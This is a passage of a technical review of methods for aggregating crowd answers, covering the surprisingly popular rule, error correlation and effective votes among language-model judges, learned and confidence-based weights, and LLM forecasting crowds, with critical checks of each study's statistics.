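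Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule shows promise with people whose knowledge has been tested. The leads are too small to establish this, and they acknowledge that their significance tests for the elections had very little power. In football, majority vote got eleven more games right when only the best quiz scorers voted, a far larger gain than the new rule added. According to Rutchick and colleagues, an earlier study by Lee and colleagues found that the rule did worse than majority vote on football games. One plausible reason is that forecasters in a correct minority are often just lucky. Unlike people who know about Harrisburg, they have no special knowledge that would lead them to expect disagreement.

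The rule can even do harm when there is no shared misconception to correct. Ai and colleagues replace people's predictions with probabilities estimated from how often models agree. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, respondent $j$ then has the weight

$$1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}(2a_{jk}-1),$$

where $a_{jk}$ is again the rate at which $j$ and $k$ agree. The best respondents agree most with the others, so they get the smallest weights. Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule, which changes the minus sign in front of the fraction to a plus. In their simulation of four respondents with competences from 0.6 to 0.9, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, majority vote 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%. All of this difference comes from two-against-two splits, because neither set of weights is uneven enough to let one respondent overrule three.

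### Machine Truth Serum

A classifier has no beliefs about how other classifiers will vote, so *Machine truth serum* (Luo and Liu, 2022) trains separate models to supply the predictions. For each classifier, these models learn to predict from an item's features what share of the other classifiers will agree with that classifier. The first version of the method, HMTS, averages the predictions and chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. The second version, DMTS, instead trains a single classifier on items with known answers to predict when the majority is wrong.

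HMTS depends on the predictions being imperfect. Luo and Liu show that if each prediction equalled the actual rate of agreement, the predicted and actual vote shares would always match, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. In practice, the models predict how classifiers vote on items with similar features, so an answer is surprisingly popular when it gets more votes than it usually does on such items. Luo and Liu's theoretical argument requires the correct minority to have better evidence than the majority, which may not be true of ordinary classifiers.

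They tested both versions on crowds of 15 classifiers, trained on data in which 6% to 10% of the labels had been deliberately reversed.

| Items | Number tested | Majority | HMTS gain in points | DMTS gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 284 | 93.0% | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Film reviews | 400 | 80.3% | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Spam emails | 2,300 | 73.6% | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Australian credit applications | 345 | 81.7% | +2.3 | +1.2 |
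| German credit applications | 500 | 76.0% | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from items on which the classifiers split eight to seven or nine to six. The spam emails included 149 such items, and the majority was right on only 42 of them. HMTS was right on 90 and DMTS on 112, but reversing every close majority verdict would have given 107 correct answers. On the film reviews, reversing the 37 close verdicts would have given 26 correct answers, compared with 16 each for HMTS and DMTS.

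If the majority is usually wrong on close votes, that suggests voters share a bias towards one answer, which a learned threshold might correct more simply than HMTS does. Luo and Liu also found that the answers HMTS corrected on the German data were mostly of one kind. They did not test such a threshold, so it is unclear how much the predictions contribute. They also report different accuracies for HMTS on the film reviews in two comparisons, 82.0% and 80.9%, and the difference is more than half the reported gain.

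### How common the patterns are

Among errors that are not uniform, bias towards one answer has the strongest evidence in ordinary data. In the earlier comparison on 16 yes-or-no datasets, Dawid-Skene had clearly higher balanced accuracy than majority vote or GLAD, which rates each person with a single ability score. Balanced accuracy favours models that correct this bias, because it weights the rarer answer as much as the common one. But Dawid-Skene also beat majority vote in ordinary accuracy on most of these datasets.

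Items that mislead most people are harder to count, because a small crowd can also be wrong by chance. Larger crowds allow a rough estimate. With 20 answers per item, majority vote was wrong on 5.7% of the film reviews and 6.6% of the tweets about companies. Some of those errors may come from close votes or mistakes in the answer key, so items that mislead most people are probably rarer than that. Even a perfect method for detecting them could raise accuracy by only a few percentage points on such data. The surprisingly popular rule would also require everyone to answer a second question about every item.

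## Shared errors and crowds of language models

An item that misleads most of a crowd makes its members wrong together. *Error correlation* measures this tendency for a pair of respondents. If $j$ and $k$ are wrong on shares $e_j$ and $e_k$ of the items, and both are wrong on a share $d_{jk}$, their error correlation is

$$r_{jk}=\frac{d_{jk}-e_je_k}{\sqrt{e_j(1-e_j)\,e_k(1-e_k)}}.$$

The correlation between two respondents' errors is zero when the errors are independent and one when both respondents are wrong on exactly the same items. Two models that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on almost 19%.

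### The effective number of votes

Suppose $k$ respondents have the same error rate $e$ and an average error correlation of $r$. The share of them who are wrong then varies from item to item with variance $e(1-e)[1+(k-1)r]/k$. For $n$ independent respondents, the variance is $e(1-e)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Nine votes with a correlation of $r=0.391$ give $9/(1+8\times 0.391)=9/4.128=2.18$ effective votes. Five such votes give 1.95, and however many votes are added, the total cannot exceed $1/r$, or 2.56.

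The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose three respondents are each wrong on 30% of items, and every pair is wrong together on 15%, which gives 1.9 effective votes. If all three are wrong whenever any two are, the majority is wrong on 15% of items. If all three are never wrong together, each pair is wrong on a separate 15% of items, and the majority is wrong on 45%. In that second crowd, a lone dissenter is always right, so a rule that sided with the dissenter whenever there was one would make no errors.

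Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations also do not determine how often every model is wrong on the same item. That rate limits the accuracy of any rule that chooses among the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of items, no such rule can exceed 95% accuracy.

### Counting the same evidence several times

The log-odds rule adds a separate term for every respondent, even if several of them provide the same evidence. Suppose three models of competence 0.7 always give the same answer, while two others of competence 0.75 answer independently. The three identical votes weigh 2.54 in total and the other two 2.20, so the rule always follows the three. It is right 70% of the time, the same as majority vote. If the three models together were given the weight of a single vote, 0.85, the rule would be right 82.5% of the time.

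Dawid-Skene also treats shared errors as evidence of skill, as it did in the earlier example of one respondent copying another. It starts from this crowd's majority verdicts and assigns a competence of 1 to the three models that share errors, but only 0.6 to the two better ones.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In AlphaNLI, the models chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses. In SNLI and MNLI, they judged whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key is the majority answer of 100 people for every dataset except RewardBench.

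| | AlphaNLI | RewardBench | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options per item | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 88.7% | 92.7% | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| Dawid-Skene | 89.5% | 92.7% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 88.7% | 92.7% | 77.7% | 72.2% |
| Best single model | 91.2% | 95.5% | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| Majority if errors were independent | 96.3% | 99.5% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Effective votes | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.18 |

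On the two tasks with two options, the best single model beat all three rules. The largest gain over majority vote was Dawid-Skene's 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, a net gain of eight correct answers. This gain would pass the sign test only if Dawid-Skene got no more than two items wrong that the majority got right.

Weighting models by accuracy did not improve the crowd's accuracy on either task, which is not surprising. Kohli estimated each model's accuracy from known answers to other items, but apparently used that accuracy as the weight instead of its log-odds. A model that is right 90% of the time then has only 1.125 times the weight of one that is right 80% of the time, compared with 1.58 times under the log-odds rule. On AlphaNLI, four models could outvote the other five only if those five had an average accuracy below 73%. The result is therefore weak evidence against log-odds weights.

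The figures for independent errors come from simulated votes that use each model's actual error rates at three levels of item difficulty. The real majorities were 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Dawid-Skene made up about a tenth of this shortfall on AlphaNLI, and accuracy weights did no better on any dataset. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, so no weighting could exceed 94.9% accuracy there, which is slightly above the figure for independent errors. Shared errors also made unanimous agreement much weaker evidence of a correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

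Mixing developers helped little. On MNLI, pairs of models from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44 and other pairs averaged 0.39, but the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and together provided about 2.6 effective votes.

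### Learned weights that beat majority vote

Ai and colleagues report much better results for learned weights. They tested two ways of estimating competence without an answer key. One finds the competences that best reproduce the observed rates of agreement between models, using the relation between agreement and competence from the section on learning from answers alone. The other uses the verdicts of their inverse version of the surprisingly popular rule as a provisional answer key. Both then apply log-odds weights, so they use correlations between answers only to estimate accuracy and do not give less weight to a model that mostly repeats another.

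The crowds came from eight models, a stronger and a weaker one from each of four families. Two of the three datasets have questions with two possible answers. In UltraFeedback, the models choose the better response in each of 56,380 pairs. In ARMMAN, named after an Indian charity, they predict whether each of 11,785 mothers will listen to her next automated health message.

| Dataset and crowd | Majority | Dawid-Skene | Learned log-odds weights | Best single model |
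|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, four stronger models | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, all eight | 70.2% | Not reported | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| ARMMAN, four stronger models | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| ARMMAN, all eight | 84.4% | Not reported | 84.9% to 85.1% | 85.3% |

The first method beat majority vote in 47 of 48 cases, and the second in 46, across 16 crowds of four on each of the three datasets. With the four stronger models, the gain was 1.5 points on UltraFeedback and 0.5 on ARMMAN. Both gains are statistically significant because the datasets are large.

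Part of the gain probably comes from ties, since four models can split two against two. If a coin toss settles ties, a majority of four is exactly as accurate as a majority of three with one model left out at random. Weights can then improve on it just by leaving out the worst model. The published figures fit this explanation. Replacing the stronger Llama model with a much smaller one did not change the accuracy of the weighted vote (73.66% on UltraFeedback and 85.78% on ARMMAN), so that vote was probably just a majority of the other three models.

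In some weaker crowds, the learned weights seem to have picked out one good model. The first method scored the same 84.30% on ARMMAN in all four crowds that contained Phi-4 and the weaker GPT model, regardless of which Qwen and Llama models were included. One of these crowds produced the largest gain in the study, 14.2 points over majority vote's 70.1%. The second method did 1.6 points worse than majority vote in that crowd, so finding the good model without an answer key was not reliable.

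Ai and colleagues also checked for correlated errors by building crowds from two model families at a time. Learned weights raised accuracy by as much as 7.7 points in these crowds. But each crowd combined two stronger models with two weaker ones, so differences in the models' accuracy could explain the gains without any correction for shared errors.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' measured effects differ less than their conclusions. Dawid-Skene gained 0.9 and 0.3 points over majority vote with Ai and colleagues' four stronger models, and 0.8 and 0.0 points on Kohli's two-option tasks. The 1.5-point gain from learned weights on UltraFeedback would need about 1,400 items to pass the sign test if the weights kept rescuing and spoiling answers at the same rates, and the gain on ARMMAN would need about 4,400. Kohli had 1,000 items per dataset, too few to detect gains of this size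 reliably.

The crowds also differed. Kohli used an odd number of models, which rules out ties on two-option items, and on MNLI their accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. Ai and colleagues put GPT-4o in the same crowds as a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so better weights could improve the crowd's accuracy more.

Kohli compares the crowd with the best single model, while Ai and colleagues exclude that comparison because identifying the best model requires an answer key. With all eight of Ai and colleagues' models, the best single model was more accurate than the weighted vote on both two-option datasets, as in Kohli's study. Adding the four weaker models reduced the weighted vote's accuracy, by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback. Adding models could not reduce accuracy if the vote used exact log-odds weights and the models' errors were independent.

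Ai and colleagues' proofs mostly assume that models make errors independently. Their extension allows items to differ in difficulty, but only by multiplying every model's log-odds on an item by the same factor, which cancels as it does in GLAD. The extension does not cover items that lead several models to the same mistake.

### Majority vote against the best single model

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) finds that voting rarely beats the best member of a crowd of three. Kim formed every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models and counted an item as correct when at least two of the three were right. This is the same as majority vote for yes-or-no items, but these datasets have more than two possible answers. The last column avoids choosing and scoring the best model on the same items.

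| Dataset | Groups of three | Majority beats best | Majority beats best chosen on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 4,060 | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 1,540 | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue, questions about documents | 1,140 | 0.6% | 3.4% |

In every group, at least one of the other two models was right on some item that the best model got wrong. But a majority vote corrects the best model only when both of the others are right, and voting replaced the best model's right answers with wrong ones about three to four times as often as it corrected its wrong answers. The groups overlap heavily, so the percentages describe these pools of models and are not estimates from thousands of separate experiments.

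Chen tested whether one could instead choose a model for each question. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3% of questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Four methods of choosing a model from the wording of the question recovered at most 9% of this 4.4-point difference, and that gain may have been luck.

A crowd can still beat its best member when its members are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge despite having only 2.6 effective votes. Ai and colleagues' weighted vote among the four stronger models beat the best of the four by half a point on each two-option dataset. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than a group of similar quality whose errors were highly correlated.

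*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports daily "buy" or "sell" calls on 24 American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a calculated 64.9% for independent errors. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all said "buy" about 96% of the time. Respondents who always give the same answer are wrong together, whatever their reasons. Positive weights cannot overturn a unanimous vote, so they could change at most the remaining 4% of verdicts.

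### Weights that discount redundancy

Accuracy weights depend on how often a model is right, while redundancy weights depend on how much its errors overlap with the others'. Kohli tested redundancy weights borrowed from portfolio theory, which spreads money across investments that do not all fall together. If $R$ is the table of error correlations and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the usual form of these weights is

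$$w\propto R^{-1}\mathbf 1.$$

These weights gained 1.4 points over majority vote on RewardBench, 0.7 on SNLI and 0.4 on MNLI, but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

Three of Kohli's models show how sensitive the formula is to the correlations between models' errors. On MNLI, the correlations were 0.60 between Claude and Gemini, 0.59 between Claude and GPT-4o, and 0.52 between Gemini and GPT-4o. Claude was the most accurate of the three but would get the smallest weight, 29% of the total, because its errors overlap most with the others'. If the correlation between Gemini and GPT-4o were 0.62 instead, Claude would get the largest weight.

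Small samples easily produce errors of that kind. Nine models have 36 pairwise correlations in addition to their nine accuracies, and each correlation depends on the few items that both models get wrong. If two models are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 items and have a correlation of 0.4, they are both wrong on only about 46 items. The estimated correlation then has a standard error of about 0.05, and inverting the full table of correlations can magnify such errors.

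Weak models can also look more independent than they are. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of items and another is wrong on 40%, including all of the first one's errors. The second model can never correct the first, yet their error correlation is only 0.41, about average for Kohli's panel. Ali (2026) found in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* that raw correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much weighted pairs of models gained. A measure adjusted for accuracy explained 67% on the main dataset.

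Turkmen and colleagues found the same problem when choosing models to judge medical statements true or false. A method that penalised overlapping answers first picked GPT-5-chat, which was right 83% of the time, then added two models that were right only 66% and 67% of the time. Their own method adds the model that contributes the most information about the correct answer, given those already chosen. With five models, its error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

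Their combination rule also became harder to estimate as the crowd grew. It learned the most probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns. On 10,000 true-or-false items made from exam questions, 8,000 of which were used for estimation, the rule's error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all 13.

The strongest evidence for modelling shared errors comes from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Its method, which needs no answer key, adds a term for each pair of judges, with separate values for items whose correct answer is yes and items whose correct answer is no. Agreement between two judges can then count for less than two votes, or even as evidence against their answer. The table shows the method's accuracy with six language models as judges.

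| Judgment | Majority | Accuracy-based weights | Pair terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Accuracy-based weights gained one to three points, and the pair terms added another seven or eight. These results contradict, at least as a general rule, Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't overcome shared errors. But the model with pair terms has 42 parameters for six judges, compared with 12 for the two-coin model, and fitting it used 1,000 to 3,000 items. With nine judges it would have 90 parameters. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the crowd was more accurate than that judge alone.

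### Human crowds

People seem to share fewer errors than language models do. Kohli estimated that ten human answers per item provide 4.0 effective votes on AlphaNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 5.8 on MNLI. These estimates correspond to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets.

But the comparison favours people. Kohli lacked complete records for individual annotators and drew each item's ten answers at random from the 100 available, which removes from the data any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The answer key is also the majority answer of those 100 people. If most of them misread an item, their error is treated as the correct answer, and the models that read it correctly are counted as sharing an error.

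Some human crowds share many errors. On the bird photographs in the previous section, about six independent workers of average competence would have done as well as the majority vote of 39 workers, although the two-coin model could recover much of the lost accuracy.

Accuracy weights cannot help if everyone is equally likely to rely on a shared source. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, simulated such crowds with a model by Kao and Couzin. On each item, every member independently uses either private evidence or a cue common to the group. Suppose each member uses private evidence 60% of the time and the cue otherwise, and that private evidence is right 70% of the time and the cue half the time. Each member is then right 62% of the time. But when the cue is wrong, about 42% of a large crowd votes correctly, so the majority is right only when the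 cue is right, which is half the time. Because all members are equally accurate, they would get equal weights, and the vote would still be less accurate than any single member.

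## Aggregators trained on questions with known answers

With enough past questions and their answers, one can fit the combining rule itself instead of scoring respondents one at a time. The standard tool is logistic regression, which models the log-odds that the answer to item $i$ is yes as

$$w_0+\sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

and finds the constant $w_0$ and the weights $w_j$ that make the known answers most probable. This has the same form as the log-odds rule, but it does not need independent errors, because it fits all the weights together. Given enough past items, regression would give the previous section's three identical models the combined weight of a single vote. The constant can also correct a bias towards one answer that the whole crowd shares.

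Trained aggregators depend on the new items resembling the old ones. Weights for particular respondents are useful only if the same people answer the new items and their error rates and the overlaps between their errors stay roughly the same. A rule that uses only the pattern of votes, such as the share of people who say yes, can be applied to new people, but they must still behave like the old crowd. If the share of items whose correct answer is yes changes, the constant will also be wrong.

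### DeepAgg

Gaunt and colleagues designed their 2016 neural network aggregator, DeepAgg, for new people and new questions. It stores nothing about particular respondents. Instead, it learns how a person's pattern of agreement with the crowd relates to the chance that the person is right. It works as follows:

1. Take the most common answer to each question as a provisional answer sheet.
2. Describe each person by the share of their answers that match the sheet, overall and on the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of the questions. Describe each question by the share of people whose answers do not match the sheet, overall and among the strongest, middle and weakest thirds of the people.
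3. Feed these eight numbers into a small neural network, which returns the probability $b$ that this person answered this question correctly.
4. Hold a new vote, weighting each answer according to $b$.
5. Use the new verdicts as the answer sheet and return to step 2.

The separate scores for easy and hard questions help the network detect luck, because someone who does better on the hard questions than the easy ones has probably guessed some answers correctly.

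The formula for the new vote assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining options. With $a$ options, a vote then has the weight

$$\ln\frac{(a-1)\,b}{1-b}.$$

On an eight-option puzzle, a person with an 80% chance of being right has a weight of 3.33. Three people who agree with one another and each have a 30% chance have a combined weight of 3.30, so the first person narrowly outvotes them. With two options, the formula is the ordinary log-odds weight, except that $b$ changes from one question to the next. DeepAgg can therefore change people's relative weights according to difficulty, which GLAD cannot do. Gaunt and colleagues also tried a second neural network in place of this formula and got almost identical results, which suggests that there is little left to learn about how to combine the probabilities once they are available.

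The researchers used 746 people's answers to 46 puzzles from the intelligence test in the Crowd IQ study, leaving out the test's easiest questions. They trained on half of the people and half of the puzzles, and tested on the other 373 people and 23 puzzles. To get enough training examples, they drew 10,000 smaller tables of answers at random from the training half.

DeepAgg was more accurate than both majority vote and DARE, which separates knowing from guessing (see the section on difficulty). But with crowds of four to ten people, all three methods scored between about 52% and 59%. Part of that range comes from crowd size, so DeepAgg's lead over majority vote in crowds of the same size was at most a few percentage points. The lead could easily be different on another set of puzzles, because the 10,000 random tables behind the averages all draw on the same 23 test puzzles, each of which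 accounts for 4.3 points of accuracy. Repeating the cycle barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 58.3% and 58.6% from the first round to the fourth.

A network that received the raw table of responses, without the eight summary numbers, only matched majority vote. Gaunt and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a network deep enough to learn the whole procedure by itself. The shortage of puzzles probably contributed as well, because 10,000 tables drawn from 23 puzzles contain information about the correct answers to only those 23. DeepAgg also needs retraining whenever the number of people or questions changes, and it requires everyone to answer every question, which is rare in human crowds.

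### Confidence as an extra input

Many trained aggregators also receive more than a yes or no from each respondent, such as their confidence, and this extra information can improve accuracy even without learning. A person who reports being 90% sure has in effect estimated their own competence on that item, so the log-odds rule can use that figure to weight their vote.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) tested this rule. Seven groups of three students judged whether sequences of red and blue disks came from a fair coin or from one that produced 60% red. Each student saw a different sequence, which kept their errors independent. Over 84 decisions, confidence weighting was 76.2% accurate and majority voting 66.7%, a net gain of eight correct decisions. The researchers designed half of the trials so that one confident person should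 overrule two unsure ones, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

A person's confidence in an answer predicts whether that answer is right much better than it predicts their accuracy on other questions. In Shirasuna and Honda (2023), *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, 150 people judged which of two Japanese cities was larger, and 149 others judged which of two countries a city was in. On average, 50 more points of confidence on a 100-point scale was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of being right on the same question in the first task and 3.0 times in the second. On a different question, the odds were only 1.0 and 1.5 times as high. Groups of the most confident people still generally did best on new questions, but they did worse when the researchers had selected them by their confidence on one question instead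 of five or ten.

Separating the value of confidence from the value of learning requires testing each without the other. Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021) come close to doing this in *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*. Online workers looked for a target shape, such as a bat, in 136 cluttered images, half of which contained it. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence. The researchers scored the trained aggregators on images not used in training.

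| Rule | Uses confidence | Uses an answer key | Set A, 64 images | Set B, 72 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | No | 73% | 69% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | Yes | No | 70% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the share of votes | No | Yes | 88% | 76% |
| Logistic regression with average confidences added | Yes | Yes | 85% | 81% |

Learning alone raised accuracy by 15 and 7 points on the two sets. Using confidence without learning lowered accuracy by three points on one set and raised it by three on the other. Adding confidence to the regression also had mixed effects, and when the researchers merged the two sets, including it lowered the accuracy of all four learning methods. Their conclusion that confidence makes these methods more accurate therefore holds only for Set B.

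The regression on vote shares has a single input, so it can learn only a threshold, not weights for individual workers. It beat majority vote by so much because people tended to answer no when they could not find the target. In Set A, the majority missed 53% of the targets, while the regression missed 16%. This is direct evidence for the learned threshold discussed in the section on errors that are not uniform. The comparison slightly favours learning because the researchers counted the majority's five ties as wrong, but settling them by coin toss would add only about two percentage points to majority vote's overall accuracy.

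A similar search for objects in 800 photographs produced a much smaller difference. Saha Roy, Mazumder and Das (2021), in *Wisdom of crowds benefits perceptual decision making across difficulty levels*, fitted weights to 17 people's confidence ratings, using 90% of the photographs for training. Their method accounts for correlations between people and also learns a threshold. The whole group's weighted decision improved on the average individual by 15%, compared with 13% for majority vote. The confidence ratings and learned weights together added only about two points, and the study does not separate their effects.

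In the largest of these experiments, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to state the probability that each of 1,200 general knowledge claims was true (*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*). They added the components of their aggregation method one at a time. The table gives approximate accuracies with 50 to 100 ratings per claim.

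| Rule | What it learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | Nothing | 62% |
| Majority vote | Nothing | 70% |
| Average probability | Nothing | 75% |
| Average log-odds | Nothing | 77% |
| Average log-odds, corrected for each person | Each person's bias and overconfidence, from 600 known answers | 82% |
| Separate model of each person's ratings | How each person rates true and false claims, without an answer key | 83% |

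The correction divides a person's stated log-odds by a factor that measures overconfidence and subtracts a term for bias. If the factor is 2 and there is no bias, a rating of 90% becomes 75%. If a person's ratings are unrelated to the truth, they all become 50% and have no influence.

Richer input thus accounts for about seven of the 12 points between majority vote and the corrected average, and learning about individuals accounts for the other five. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, because learning from yes-or-no votes alone would also have improved accuracy somewhat. The last model in the table uses a version of the Dawid-Skene procedure that works with probabilities. With many ratings from each person, it did as well without an answer key as the rule that had 600 known answers.

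Known answers were more useful for a crowd of strangers. Stinson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on half of the people and claims and tested it on the other half. Its inputs were a claim's average rating and four measures of how the ratings were spread around that average. Such a model could learn, for example, that a few very confident yes ratings among many unsure ones often indicate a true claim. With 188 ratings per claim, it reached about 83% accuracy without using any information about the raters. It needed at least 100 claims with known answers to be competitive, and with 25 or fewer ratings per claim it was no longer significantly better than averaging log-odds.

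### Fifteen language models as forecasters

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, applied trained aggregation to forecasts by language models. Fifteen models, from small ones that run on a desktop computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, stated probabilities without internet access for questions from Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. Douven fitted a logistic regression and a neural network to 160 questions settled before September 2025 and tested them on 94 settled later, after every language model's training data ended.

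The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Accuracy | Right out of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% | 54 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% | 57 |
| Plain average | 0.313 | 51.1% | 48 |

A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the neural network's score and only slightly worse than the regression's. Replacing the plain average with that constant would give seven eighths of the regression's improvement, so most of the improvement may come from removing overconfidence. The regression's forecast was closer to the outcome than the average's on only 46 of the 94 questions, which fits this explanation. A cautious rule can be further from the outcome on most questions and still have the better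 Brier score, because a forecast of 60% scores 0.45 better than one of 90% if the event doesn't happen and only 0.15 worse if it does.

Accuracy is a better guide to the value of the weights, but 94 questions are too few to measure it well, since the standard error of each accuracy is about five points. The correct answer was no for 50 of the questions, so always answering no would have been right 53.2% of the time, more often than the plain average. The neural network got nine more answers right than the average, but this lead would pass the sign test only if the network missed no more than four questions that the average got right. The regression's lead of six would pass only if it missed no questions that the average got right.

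Comparing pairs of statements gives better evidence that the trained rules captured some real information. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the plain average rated the true one higher 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. The regression did so 63.3% of the time and the neural network 65.7%. By a standard approximation, a result at least as far from 50% as the regression's would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

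None of these figures measures a gain over majority vote, because the inputs were probabilities and the baseline was their average. The median of the 15 forecasts would be closer to a majority vote, since it is above 50% exactly when at least eight models lean towards yes. Douven reports a Brier score of 0.343 for the median but not its accuracy.

### What negative weights mean

Nine of the 15 models received negative weights in the regression, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the crowd's forecast. Under the log-odds rule, a negative weight means a respondent is worse than chance. That could explain some of these weights, because all five small models tended to rate false statements above true ones on the 208 questions Douven first collected. The ten larger models did not, so at least four of the negative weights went to models that were better than chance.

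A model's regression weight depends on what its forecasts add to those of the other models. Suppose one model has useful information but tends to expect dramatic events, and another has the same tendency but less information. Giving the second model a negative weight subtracts some of its forecast from the first, which removes part of their shared error. Douven favours an explanation of this kind and reports that models with more independent errors had larger weights, positive or negative, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Among 15 models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Regression also tends to produce large weights of opposite sign when its inputs are very similar and there are few training questions. Both were true here, so a different set of 160 questions might have given negative weights to different models.

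Douven also searched for a simple formula that would imitate the neural network. One formula used only two models, subtracting Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and converting the difference into a forecast with the logistic function. It scored 0.243 on the 94 test questions, almost as well as the regression. But the difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. Forecasts this close to 50% are unlikely to score much worse than 0.25, whichever models are used. The test was also not clean, because Douven had used 48 of the 94 questions to find the formula.

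Many of the training questions were also settled before some models' training data ended, so those models might have remembered the outcomes instead of forecasting them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the questions settled before its cutoff and 44.2% of those settled after it. A regression fitted to the older questions can give a model more weight for remembering outcomes, which doesn't help on new questions. Douven points out that this makes the trained rules' lead over the average more impressive, since their weights were learned under different conditions.

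Better information would have helped much more than better weights. The plain average of the models had a Brier score of 0.266 on the 208 questions, while the market's probabilities in August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, scored 0.132.

### Weighting forecasters by track record

Human forecasting tournaments provide the records needed for such weights, because the organisers eventually learn every outcome. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds: Prediction Markets vs. Prediction Polls* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared markets, in which people bet on events, with polls, in which they state probabilities. According to the researchers' account in Scientific American, they randomly assigned participants to a market or a poll over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But polls of teams did better than the markets once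 the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and recalibrated the result.

This shows that the three adjustments helped together, but not how much the track records contributed. Recalibration often moves an average further from 50%, which can improve its Brier score but never changes a yes-or-no verdict. Recent forecasts are also better because more news is available, regardless of the forecasters' skill. The team members were not independent respondents, because they worked together, in groups of up to 15 according to Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

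Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, measure each person's contribution relative to the group and give weight only to people whose contribution is positive. A forecaster's own score is not always the best basis for a weight, because someone with a worse score can still improve the crowd's. Suppose two events both happen. Two forecasters each gave them probabilities of 100% and 20%, for a Brier score of 0.32, and a third gave them 30% and 60%, for a slightly worse score of 0.325. Adding the third forecaster to the average improves the crowd's score from 0.32 to 0.25, because the third forecaster was closer on the second event, where the other two were most wrong.

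Track records grow slowly compared with the number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart. If one forecaster always states 80%, another always states 70%, and both are right as often as they say, their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.21. Assuming their errors are independent, each needs to answer about 146 questions before that difference is twice its standard error. *Elite-Only Financial Markets* describes one set of tournament data that covers 1,300 forecasters and four years, but only 147 questions.
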